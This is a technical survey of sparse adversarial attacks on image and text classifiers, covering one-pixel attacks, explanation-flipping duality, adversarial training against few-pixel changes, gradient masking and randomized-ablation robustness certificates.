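In a ResNet, a one-pixel change that switched the classification to "automobile" began as a small spot and strongly affected more than a quarter of the map by the last layer. Averaging across filters showed that the difference was concentrated in some of them, so taking the maximum makes the effect look larger.

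Some spreading is unavoidable in this kind of network. A 3 by 3 filter spreads a pixel's effect to 9 positions, the next layer spreads it to 25, and after 16 such layers a central pixel can affect the whole of a 32 by 32 image. The maps could explain the flips only if they looked different when an attack fails.

Vargas and Su mapped the absolute differences that attacks cause inside the network. The average maps for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were very similar, except that the failed changes tended to be farther from the centre of the image. In one failed attack with a strong effect on the last layer, the network's confidence in the right answer fell from 99% to 52%. In another with a similar map, it fell only from 100% to 99%. A large disturbance inside the network is evidently not enough to make an attack succeed. It presumably also has to favour a particular wrong class over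 the right one, and a map of absolute differences can't show that.

In the one-pixel tests, a successful change often still worked at an adjacent pixel but rarely at a random one. This shows that vulnerable positions cluster, as the exhaustive search on MNIST also found. Vargas and Su go further and conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are its receptive fields, the patches of the image that individual filters cover, rather than single pixels. They reason that a filter gives the same result for neighbouring pixels, but a filter has a separate weight for each position, and two-thirds of the attacks failed when the change was moved by one pixel.

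### Do many small changes have to add up?

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the result of tiny shifts adding up. Su and colleagues suggested that this accumulation "might not be necessary", because they had fooled networks on a considerable number of images by changing a single pixel in each.

An attacker doesn't have to change many features. But moving one pixel across its range is a different kind of small change from moving many pixels slightly, and explaining one kind doesn't explain the other. The table compares a pixel that goes from black to white with a typical L∞ attack on a CIFAR-10 image.

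| | One pixel from black to white | Every colour value by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed | 3 | 3,072 |
| Largest change (L∞) | 1 | 0.03 |
| L2 distance | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 3 | 96 |

The two changes have almost exactly the same L2 distance, but they exploit different weaknesses, and a real network can have both. As in the linear example at the start, the first change exploits an unusually large weight and the second exploits the number of features.

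Small changes that accumulate across many pixels also fool classifiers more often than a change to one pixel. Su and colleagues compared their one-pixel attack with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly. The fast gradient sign method fooled Network in Network on 93.67% of images and VGG16 on 90.93%, while the one-pixel attack succeeded on about a third.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested more directly whether large changes to individual values are important. The experiment gave attacks a fixed L1 budget and limited how far each colour value could move. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 4, enough to move four colour values across their full range. Without the limit on each value, one attack fooled a ResNet-18 on 96.0% of the images the network had classified correctly. When no value could move by more than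 16/255, using the whole budget meant changing at least 64 values, and the attack still succeeded on 92.7%.

Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, limits of 32/255 or less on the change to each feature preserved a median of 97% of the original success. For ordinary networks, then, many small changes can replace a few large ones of the same total size. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more. The experiment didn't restrict the number of features changed, so even the attacks without the extra limit could spread their changes widely. It therefore doesn't measure how strong a one-pixel attack is.

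Effects may also accumulate in one-pixel attacks, but inside the network. Changing a single pixel alters many internal values, and later layers add up their effects. The propagation maps are consistent with this idea, although they don't measure how much each altered value contributes to the final score.

However the effect of a change builds up, it has to exceed the margin, so small margins must be part of any explanation. The mistakes in Su and colleagues' experiments also suggest that small margins matter. Changing one pixel often made the network classify a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. For most pairs of classes, mistakes were about equally common in both directions, as one would expect if they happen mainly where the network can barely tell the two classes apart. There were exceptions. For example, ships were often mistaken for airplanes, but airplanes seldom for ships.

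### When one feature can outweigh all the others

The most complete theory of L0 attacks concerns a simple model of data. In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) considered two equally common classes. Each feature is random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, shifted slightly one way for the first class and the other way for the second. Without an attacker, the best classifier is linear, and they scaled the shifts so that it misclassifies 15.9% of inputs.

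A single change of unlimited size is enough to ruin any linear classifier, since the attacker can push the sum to whichever side is wrong. (The paper puts the resulting error at one half, but by its own definition the error is 100% for any linear classifier that uses its input at all.)

Delgosha and colleagues propose truncation as a remedy. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the k largest and the k smallest products, and adds up the rest. Suppose the products are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which sum to 1.0. An attacker who changes the 0.5 to −100 lowers the ordinary sum to −99.5. With k = 1, the truncated sum discards the −100 and the 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2 is still positive.

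If all n features are equally informative, the number of features an attacker can change has a sharp threshold near √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. As n grows, an attacker who can change far fewer features than this does no damage to the truncated classifier, while one who can change far more reduces every classifier to guessing. For example, with 10,000 features, each shifted by 0.01 standard deviations, the values for the two classes overlap so much that an attacker has to replace only about 0.8% of them, or 80 features on average, to make the two classes statistically identical. The altered input then contains no information about its original class, so any classifier can only guess.

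The threshold applies to very large inputs, and the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 10,000 features and one changed feature, the paper's upper bound on the error is 61%, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing.

The more interesting case for real classifiers is when one feature is more informative than the rest. That feature is very useful on ordinary inputs, but it also gives the attacker the most influence. In an example with a million features, one has a shift of 0.01 and the others have shifts of about 0.001. If the truncated classifier uses the strong feature, it can withstand roughly 100 changes, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If it discards that feature, it can withstand roughly 1,000 and loses almost no accuracy.

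*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extended the theory to noise that isn't bell-shaped. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) showed that truncation combined with adversarial training comes close to the best possible result in the original model.

Truncation is also a counterexample to the conjecture by Shamir and colleagues that piecewise linear networks will always have few-feature adversarial examples. Delgosha and colleagues repeat the claim that every piecewise linear classifier fails, but their own classifier is piecewise linear, because it sorts numbers and adds up the middle ones, which a ReLU network could do exactly. With two classes, the path-following algorithm should need about three changes, but for large enough inputs the truncated classifier withstands many more. The algorithm would get stuck because moving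 a feature further has no effect once the classifier has discarded it, so the equations no longer have a solution. Shamir and colleagues had ruled out this case as infinitely unlikely. It is unlikely in a random network, but a designer can build it in. A standard network layer instead adds up all its weighted inputs, so one extreme value can outweigh the others.

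## What does a successful flip tell us about the model?

A successful flip proves that the classifier's answer on one input depends on the features the attacker changed. It doesn't prove that the new answer is wrong, because the change may have altered the true class. It also reveals little about why the classifier gave its original answer. When an attack flips the answer on a small photograph by changing one pixel, changing any one of dozens of other pixels would often have worked too.

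### When the new answer is the right one

Most attacks are counted as successful whenever the classifier's answer changes, without checking whether the input's true class has changed too. That is fairly safe when five scattered pixels change in a photograph, but less safe with text. Human raters judged that even the mildest one-word attack had moved 7% of film reviews and 13% of news items out of their original class.

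One field in a record may rightly decide the outcome. If a bank refuses anyone who went bankrupt in the past year, changing the bankruptcy field from "no" to "yes" should flip the answer. The same is true of income for the applicant in the earlier credit-scoring tree, who was $500 short of the threshold. If their income really rises by $500, "approve" is correct under the bank's rule. If they lied, the classifier still gave the right answer for the record it received, and the bank's mistake was not checking the income. A count of single-field flips includes these correct answers as well as real errors, such as a detector passing a phishing page because someone added links to it.

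Banks can use such flips to explain their decisions. "You would have got the loan if your income had been $500 higher" is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have led to a different outcome. Finding one is the same mathematical problem as finding an adversarial example, but the changed input is adversarial only if the model's new answer is wrong.

### Changes that people notice and robust models miss

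With a larger budget, even a few-pixel attack can change what an image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, did this deliberately with handwritten digits from MNIST. Their method aims to change a person's answer and never consults the classifier under test:

1. Take a digit, for example an 8. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of other digits slightly, and pick the one that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. This might be a 3.
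2. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half of the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
3. Copy different combinations of these clusters from the 3 into the 8. Use a network trained to generate digits to judge which result looks most like a real 3.

They altered 100 digits in this way and showed them, mixed with unaltered ones, to 40 people. For 55 of the 100, at least 70% of the people who labelled the digit agreed on a new label. These successful changes altered an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. People gave unanimous labels to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

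Tramèr and colleagues then gave six classifiers the digits that people now read differently. A good classifier should change its answer too. The table compares how often each classifier did so with its robust accuracy under an ordinary attack on 25 pixels.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels | Agrees with people's new label |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% |
| L∞-trained network | 0% | 56% |
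| ABS, which compares the input with learned models of each digit | 43% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS, a version for black-and-white images | 63% | 47% |
| A defence designed for L0 attacks | 45% | 38% |
| L2-trained network | 40% | 27% |

The undefended network was the easiest to fool with an ordinary attack, but it was also the most likely to give the correct new label when the digit had really changed. The defence designed for L0 attacks misclassified 62% of the digits that had really changed, either keeping the old label or giving another wrong one.

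The order among the defended classifiers is less certain. Each percentage in the last column comes from only about 55 images, so its standard error is six or seven points. The relationship between robustness and agreement with people is also loose, since the L∞-trained network was no more robust than the undefended one in this test but still agreed with people less often. In a second, more direct experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks against L1 attacks of increasing size. Robust accuracy at 25 pixels rose from 41% to 59% and then 65%, while agreement with people on the altered digits fell.

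In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, though it doesn't define an 8. A classifier that relies on such a clue can be accurate and hard to attack, and still be wrong when someone redraws part of the digit. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because the test set contains no digits redrawn this way.

A larger robustness budget therefore isn't always better. The budget should stay below the number of changes that would alter the true class, but that number varies from image to image. In one example, changing 20 well-chosen pixels turns a 3 into a 5, while adding 20 stray dots to the same image would leave it a 3. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that avoids this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If some distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could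 keep a single example of each class, give every new image the class of its nearest example, and never make a mistake.

Handwritten digits are an extreme case because a short stroke can turn one digit into another. Changing twenty scattered pixels is much less likely to turn a photographed cat into a dog, so most flips at that budget on CIFAR-10 are probably real errors by the classifier.

### Minimal explanations and minimal flipping sets

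If a flip is an error, the changed features might still explain the classifier's original answer. For one strict kind of explanation, the exact relationship between the explanation and the changed features can be proved logically.

Call a set of features an explanation if holding them at their current values guarantees the answer, whatever values the other features take. Call a set of features a flipping set if changing only those features can alter the answer. Either kind of set is minimal if it stops working when any feature is left out. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that

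*the minimal explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every minimal flipping set, and the same holds with the two kinds of set swapped.*

Every explanation shares at least one feature with every flipping set. If they shared none, we could hold the explanation's features fixed, which guarantees the answer, and still change the answer by changing the flipping set's features, which is a contradiction. Conversely, any set of features that overlaps with every flipping set is an explanation. The features outside it don't contain a complete flipping set, so changing them can't alter the answer while the set is held fixed.

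For example, suppose that a loan applicant has a high income, a stable job and a guarantor, and the bank's classifier approves the loan. The reasons for the approval depend on the classifier's rule:

| Rule for approval | Minimal explanations | Minimal flipping sets |
|---|---|---|
| All three are required | {income, job, guarantor} | {income}, {job}, {guarantor} |
| Any two are enough | {income, job}, {income, guarantor}, {job, guarantor} | the same three pairs |
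| A guarantor is enough, and so are income and job together | {guarantor}, {income, job} | {income, guarantor}, {job, guarantor} |

The top row has the same structure as an example in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), and the bottom row matches one in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021).

Under the strictest rule, an attacker can flip the answer by changing any one of the income, the job or the guarantor. A successful attack on the income correctly shows that the approval depended on it, but the approval depended just as much on the other two. Under the rule in the bottom row, no single change flips the answer, although the guarantor alone is enough to explain the approval.

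Every successful attack changes at least one feature in every minimal explanation of the answer. If it changes only one feature, that feature belongs to all of them. An answer is harder to flip when it has several explanations, no two of which share a feature, because the attacker must change at least one feature in each. With ten such explanations, the attacker must change at least ten features.

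Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, had already proved a related result that applies to all inputs at once, and illustrated it on MNIST. They trained small networks to tell two digits apart, such as 5 and 6, and let only the pixels in a small patch vary between black and white. For one picture of a 5 with a 20-pixel patch, the network answered "6" if all 20 pixels were white and "5" if any of them was black. The white pixels presumably close the gap that separates a 5 from a 6, in which case a person might also call the altered picture a 6.

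The patch was necessary because each step of the calculation involves problems that no known method solves quickly in every case, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Sparse attacks can speed up the calculation. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) describes a method that runs batches of them on a text classifier and collects the sets of changed features. Any explanation must include at least one feature from each set, so small sets narrow the possibilities fastest.

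The definition is also very strict, because an explanation must guarantee the classifier's answer for every possible setting of the other features, including patterns of noise that no camera would produce. For a whole photograph, an explanation would probably have to include a large part of the image.

### Mapping the pixels that can flip an image

Since one flip identifies only one flipping set, learning more about an image requires many of them. The original one-pixel attack is poorly suited to this because its candidates gather around a single promising pixel. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, modified the search to keep them apart. Their method, VrdAttack, divides each candidate's fitness by a measure of crowding:

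shared fitness = fitness / sum over all candidates of max(0, 1 − d/4),

where d is the distance in pixels to each candidate, counting the candidate itself at distance zero. A candidate with no neighbours within four pixels keeps its full fitness. One with two others at a distance of two pixels has a crowding of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which halves its fitness.

Zhao and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly.

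| | ResNet-18 | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that one pixel can flip | 28.4% | 32.6% | 60.2% |
| Different pixels found per such image | 37.3 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Different pixels found by ten runs of the original attack | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The success rates for ResNet-18 and Network in Network fit the earlier measurements. The rate for VGG16 is nearly twice what Su and colleagues found on the original test set, and the reason is unclear.

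An average vulnerable image has about 40 pixels that can each flip the network's answer on their own. Ten runs of the original attack find only one to three of them, so getting the same pixel repeatedly is not evidence that it is special. The duality result implies that every minimal explanation of the network's answer includes all 40 or so, so it would be arbitrary to call any one of them the cause.

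The true number is probably higher. Zhao and colleagues also ran a small search at every pixel, using twice as many queries in total, and found only 23 to 32 pixels per image. That search covered every position, so it must have missed some of the damaging colours. VrdAttack deliberately spreads out its 200 final candidates, so it can miss pixels too.

On larger ImageNet photographs, changing one pixel flipped the prediction for 11.7% of images with AlexNet and 10.7% with ResNet-50. VrdAttack found that each vulnerable image had an average of 28.5 such pixels for AlexNet and 21.6 for ResNet-50, out of 50,176.

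Zhao and colleagues then separated the objects in the CIFAR-10 images from their backgrounds. Between 61% and 67% of the vulnerable images had at least one vulnerable pixel in the background, and the background contained 29% to 40% of all vulnerable pixels. They suggest that networks may therefore rely too much on irrelevant details. But they don't report what share of the image area is background. If it is half, background pixels are less likely to be vulnerable than object pixels. A background pixel near the object can also affect how the network processes the object.

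Pairs of networks shared only 5% to 8% of their vulnerable pixels, and all three shared 1.2%. This suggests that the map reflects the network more than the photograph. But the real overlap may be larger, because two runs on the same network would also find somewhat different pixels. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much those runs would differ.

Sparse changes to more than one pixel can transfer between networks much better than one-pixel changes. Lin and colleagues designed their attack to keep the number of changed values small without fixing it in advance. Changes found on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16, a similar network, 99.1% of the time and ResNet-152, a quite different one, 55.1% of the time. Networks must therefore share some weaknesses, even if the single pixels that can flip an image's label are seldom the same from one network to another.

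### What the changes do to the scores

We cannot tell from a damaging pixel's location how it disrupts the classification. Lin and colleagues distinguish "obscuring noise", which hides the true class, from "leading noise", which steers the network towards a particular wrong class.

The scores show whether a change removed evidence for the original class or added evidence for the new one. The photograph from the first section scores 4.1 for cat and 3.6 for dog. A change could flip the answer to "dog" by lowering the cat score to 3.4 or by raising the dog score to 4.4, with the other score unchanged. The scores are more informative than the propagation maps, which show only how strongly a change disturbs the network, but they don't show which visual pattern the network responded to.

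Changes to groups of neighbouring pixels might tell us something about the model. One version of Heshmati and colleagues' attack counts the overlapping square windows affected by its changes, instead of the changed pixels. With 4 by 4 windows at every position, a changed pixel lies in 16 of them. Changing two distant pixels affects 32 windows, but changing two adjacent pixels affects only 20. Minimising the number of affected windows therefore pushes the changes together into patches.

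On ordinary networks, the patches lay partly on the object, but people could make little sense of them. On two networks trained to resist attacks, the patches looked more like parts of the new class. Heshmati and colleagues present these as counterfactual explanations, which show how the image would have to differ for each network to classify it differently. When they targeted the class "snail" on both networks, the changes differed, which suggests that the two had learned different representations of a snail.

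The evidence for this is thin. It consists of a few pictures made from two photographs, and the study didn't test whether other people see the new class in them. The study also scores each attack by how well its changes match a saliency map, an estimate of how sensitive the output is to each pixel. But the changes themselves also reflect sensitivity, so a match doesn't establish what the network used to reach its answer. The changes are also large for a few-feature attack. On ImageNet, the version designed only to group pixels changed an average of 666 pixels for a ResNet-152 and 860 for a vision transformer, even when any wrong class counted as success.

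If a patch turns the picture into one of a snail, then "snail" is arguably the right answer and the attack hasn't exposed an error. A good counterfactual explanation makes sense to people, whereas a good adversarial example changes the label when it shouldn't. An attack on a robust network may produce counterfactual explanations because adversarial examples are harder to find there.

### Importance, sensitivity and vulnerability

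Saliency maps and few-feature attacks often highlight different pixels, as some of Zhao and colleagues' pictures show. The researchers suggest this casts doubt on current ways of explaining networks. But the two methods measure different things, so they can disagree even for a simple linear classifier.

Suppose that a classifier has three features, each between 0 and 1, and the margin is

0.05 + 1.0 × A + 0.5 × B − 0.8 × C.

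For an input with A = 0.1, B = 1 and C = 0, the margin is 0.65.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: change in margin per unit of change | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Importance: contribution of the current value | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Vulnerability: largest possible fall in margin | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Margin after the worst change | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The classifier is most sensitive to A, but B contributes the most to the score, and only C can flip the answer on its own. C currently contributes nothing to the score, but the answer depends on C staying low. Holding C at 0 guarantees the answer whatever A and B are, so {C} is also the only minimal explanation under the formal definition. Similarly, a dark patch of sky in an image may add nothing to the score for "ship", but a bright dot there might add a lot to the score for "airplane".

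Sensitivity is an even poorer guide to vulnerability in a deep network, because gradients predict the effects of full-size pixel changes badly. But importance and vulnerability are sometimes closely related. In experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between minimal flipping sets and the output of SHAP, a widely used method for scoring how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

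### The answer depends on how one counts

A few-feature attack finds a sparse adversarial direction, which is a direction in input space that changes the prediction and has only a few nonzero coordinates. The attacker imposes the sparsity, so finding such a direction doesn't mean that the network uses only a few features. In the linear example with one weight of 0.6 and 999 weights of 0.02, the shortest path to the decision boundary changes all 1,000 features. An attacker limited to one feature must move the input farther to reach the boundary.

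How sparse an attack is also depends on whether we count colour values or pixels. Heshmati and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 network twice, first minimising the number of colour values changed and then the number of pixels changed. The first attack changed 14 colour values in 10 pixels on average, and the second changed 18 colour values in 6 pixels. The two attacks lead to different maps of where the network is weak.

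One can also describe an image as a mixture of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. A grey image with 1,024 pixels needs 1,024 patterns. If each pattern has an L2 length of 1, changing one pattern's strength by 1 typically shifts each pixel by about 1/32, because 1,024 × (1/32)² = 1. A shift of 1/32 is almost exactly the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. So a small shift to every pixel can be a one-feature attack when the features are wave patterns, and changing one pixel can slightly alter nearly all the patterns.

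Pixels are a sensible unit for an attacker who edits image files, and application fields are the obvious unit for a loan applicant. These units describe what the attacker can change, and we have no reason to expect a network's internal features to correspond to them.

### Patterns across many flips

Flips are better evidence of what a model has learned when the same pattern recurs across many inputs. For example, one-pixel changes tend to turn cats into dogs but hardly ever into automobiles. Small margins must be part of the reason, and Zhao and colleagues add that the damaging pixels are mostly on the animal itself.

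When changing one pixel makes a network label a ship as an airplane, that pixel is often in the background. Zhao and colleagues link this, and the rarity of the reverse mistake, to what the pictures contain. About 60 of 100 ship pictures included sky, which is also typical of airplane pictures, while only 7 of 100 airplane pictures included sea. A network that had learned to associate sky with airplanes would behave this way. The explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by retraining the network on ships without sky and checking whether it still mistakes ships for airplanes more often than the reverse.

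The vulnerable pixels also tend to differ from one wrong class to another. Only 2% to 3% of them could push an image into more than one wrong class, so a pixel that can change the prediction to "dog" usually can't change it to "deer". A map of vulnerable pixels therefore combines several maps, one for each neighbouring class.

Patterns in successful flips are clearest in text, because a person can check what the words mean. The word "Linux" can flip BERT's answer on about half of the news sentences, so the classifier has evidently learned to give it a lot of weight in many contexts. A single flip could have been an accident of the sentence. Unlike a single damaging pixel, the word also suggests a remedy, such as adding business stories that mention Linux to the training data.

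### What the rates measure about fragility

An attack success rate is a worst-case measure. It estimates the share of inputs for which a damaging change exists within the budget, and readers can infer little from it about the effect of a random change.

VrdAttack's results allow a rough comparison. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 28.4% of images had a vulnerable pixel, with 37.3 such pixels per image on average. The chance that a random pixel in a random image is one of them is

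28.4% × 37.3 / 1,024 ≈ 1%.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the same calculation gives 10.7% × 21.6 / 50,176, or about one in 22,000. The ImageNet network looks less than three times as safe by the usual success rate, but more than 200 times as safe against a change to a random pixel. The calculation overstates the risk from a random change by treating every new colour in a vulnerable pixel as damaging, and understates it by leaving out the vulnerable pixels that the search missed.

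The success rate also doesn't measure how easy it is to find a change that flips the classification. Suppose two classifiers can each be flipped on 30% of images by setting one pixel to an extreme colour, which an attacker can do in 8,192 ways. On each vulnerable image, one of these changes works against the first classifier and 800 work against the second. An attacker who can check all 8,192 succeeds on 30% of images against both. With only ten random guesses, the attacker succeeds on about 0.04% of images against the first and 19% against the second.

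For text, ρ measures how common damaging words are, but studies of few-pixel attacks seldom report a similar measure. The most useful measure depends on the threat. The operator of a camera with a faulty sensor needs to know the effect of random changes. The operator of a spam filter, whose opponents can send many messages, benefits more from knowing how many attempts a successful change usually takes.

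## Can a classifier be made robust to changes in a few features?

Training on few-pixel attacks makes an image classifier much harder to fool, though less so than the first tests suggested. One CIFAR-10 network keeps about 80% accuracy when the attack used in its training changes 20 pixels, but other attacks reduce this to 47%. A second approach is to prove that no change to a few features can alter the classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, these proofs typically cover changes to 7 to 13 pixels, and the classifier becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

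### Training on sparse attacks

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images, then adjusts the network's weights to classify the attacked images correctly. Because the attack runs on every batch, it must find damaging changes within a few steps, which rules out most few-pixel attacks. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS, the random search, was almost useless for training when limited to 20 steps. Training on PGD0 also fails, as the earlier comparison of attacks showed.

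Zhong and Liu's own gradient attack, sPGD, is fast enough to use in training, and they used it in two training methods. The first, sAT, trains the network only on attacked images. The second, sTRADES, trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for an attacked image and its original differ. In both methods, the attack can change 120 pixels during training, although only 20 pixels can be changed in the test. The higher limit probably makes up for some of the weakness of a 20-step attack.

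An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.9% of unaltered images correctly, but none after sparse-AutoAttack changes 20 pixels in each. A network trained with sAT classifies 84.5% correctly before the attack and 36.2% after it, and one trained with sTRADES classifies 89.8% correctly before and 61.7% after. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, sAT is more accurate than ordinary training on unaltered images (86.2% against 83.0%), and it still classifies 61.2% correctly after 200 pixels are changed.

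### Why this training is harder

Running 20 attack steps for every batch makes training slow. On one graphics processor, sTRADES took 5.5 hours for CIFAR-10 and 359 hours for the ImageNet subset. Developers who train against small dense changes often save time with a one-step attack. When Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a one-step sPGD in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, sAT's robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0%.

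The network had learned to resist only the one-step attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. One such network correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images but 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack. The attack uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the changes may have revealed the label to the network.

Under L∞ and L2 limits, this failure comes from changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this was also the cause here by shrinking the one-step changes to various fractions of their full size, but the network's accuracy never fell below 69.1%. Sparse-AutoAttack, which fooled the network on every image, changed quite different pixels, so the one-step attack had been changing the wrong ones.

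Few-pixel training is also unstable because a slight change in the network's weights can move the worst attack on an image to a completely different set of pixels, which abruptly changes the direction in which training should adjust the weights. Two attacks that each change a different set of 120 pixels can be about 27 apart in L2 distance, whereas two attacks within the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 are at most 3.5 apart, and two within the usual L2 limit of 0.5 are at most 1 apart. Zhong and colleagues found that the slope of the training loss changes more sharply with the weights in few-pixel training than under the other three limits, even when the attack could change only one pixel.

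### What loss smoothing adds

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace "certainly a cat" with something like "90% cat, 6% dog", so that the loss reacts less violently to a change in the prediction. The trade-off loss mixes unaltered and attacked images:

loss = (1 − α) × loss on the unaltered image + α × loss on the attacked image.

The first term doesn't depend on the attack, so it stays smooth when the worst set of pixels changes. A smaller α makes training steadier but puts less weight on robustness.

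With one-step attacks, the trade-off loss alone raised robust accuracy only from 0.0% to 2.6%, while soft labels based on the network's own earlier predictions raised it to 29.3%. The sTRADES method, which already contains both ideas, reached a robust accuracy of 31.0%. Adding the soft labels from earlier predictions and random noise in the training images raised its robust accuracy to 63.0%.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training time | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels (sparse-AutoAttack) |
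|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 steps | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES, 20 steps, extra smoothing | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| sTRADES, one step, extra smoothing | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

The time saved is large, but with 20 steps, the extra smoothing raises robust accuracy by only 3.8 points while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by 7.6 points. By these figures, the extra smoothing reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than two-thirds of the images are under attack.

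### High scores against the training attack

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured the robust accuracy of sAT and sTRADES against several attacks that could change 20 pixels.

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| sPGD, stronger of its two versions | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| GRS and sparse-AutoAttack combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |

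Testing sAT only with sPGD, the attack it was trained on, would give a robust accuracy more than twice the true value. Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, fools it far more often, so sAT is still vulnerable but its gradients don't reveal the weakness. Researchers call this gradient masking.

When the GRS researchers used the gradient to choose which changed pixel to restore, the attack lost 36% more of its progress on sAT than when they chose at random, and 52% more on sTRADES. On these models, following the gradient tends to undo the pixel changes that help the attack most.

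The gap also widens as more pixels are changed. When the number of changed pixels rises from 5 to 30, sAT's robust accuracy falls from 80.1% to 72.0% as measured with sPGD, but from 71.2% to 19.7% as measured with an earlier version of GRS.

Another experiment by Zhong and Liu shows that even the GRS figures are too high. They attacked the same sTRADES network by changing only pixels in two 3 by 3 squares, and robust accuracy fell to 46.7%. Two such squares contain 18 pixels, so an attacker allowed to change 20 pixels could have made all of these changes. The network's true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is therefore at most about 47%, lower than the GRS figure of 58%.

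The difference is much larger on the ImageNet subset. The sAT network kept 61.2% accuracy when sparse-AutoAttack could change 200 pixels anywhere, but only 10.0% when the attack used two 10 by 10 squares, which contain at most 200 pixels. Zhong and Liu take this as a sign that training doesn't protect against unfamiliar kinds of change. The squares are within the same 200-pixel limit, so the result also shows that the unrestricted search missed most of the successful attacks. A search that swaps scattered pixels is unlikely to form a solid square.

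Training on images altered with squares raised robust accuracy against such changes from 46.7% to 72.3% in the CIFAR-10 test and from 10.0% to 35.8% on the ImageNet subset. This protection is specific to the kind of change used in training. Similarly, retraining BERT on one-word changes did little against attacks that changed several words.

The one-step network with extra smoothing shows less gradient masking, since it kept 67.2% accuracy under sPGD and 65.4% under Sparse-RS. That is a good sign, but Zhong and colleagues left squares and other shapes for future work, and the GRS tests didn't include this network.

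### Certificates from hiding most of the image

A certificate doesn't depend on how good an attack is. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtained one by making the classifier decide from many incomplete copies of an image:

1. Make a copy that keeps a few randomly chosen pixels and marks all the others as missing.
2. Ask a network, trained on such copies, to classify it.
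3. Repeat thousands of times and output the class with the most votes.

An attacker who changes a few pixels can change the votes only of copies that keep at least one of those pixels. The other copies are the same as they would have been without the attack.

Take an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, of which each copy keeps 45, and an attacker who changes 8. A copy is unaffected if all 8 changed pixels fall among the 739 hidden ones, which has a probability of

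(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.62.

About 38% of the copies can therefore contain a changed pixel. In the worst case, the attack switches all of their votes from the right class to another. If the right class had more than 88% of the votes before the attack, it keeps more than 50% and still wins, whichever 8 pixels the attacker changes and whatever their new values are.

In general, with d pixels, e kept and r changed, the share of copies that can see a change is

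Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e),

where C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e things from n. The certificate holds if the winning class has more than 50% + Δ of the votes. In practice Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from 10,000 random copies, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

Keeping more pixels makes the network more accurate, but more copies then contain a changed pixel. With 45 pixels kept, 12 changed pixels would appear in more than half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't certify robustness to more than 11 changed pixels.

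| Data | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 93.0% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

The median includes misclassified images as failures, which lowers it on ImageNet. Among the ImageNet images with a certificate for the right class, the median was 33 pixels. The formula gives at most 34 when 1,000 pixels are kept, so the votes on most of these images must have been nearly unanimous.

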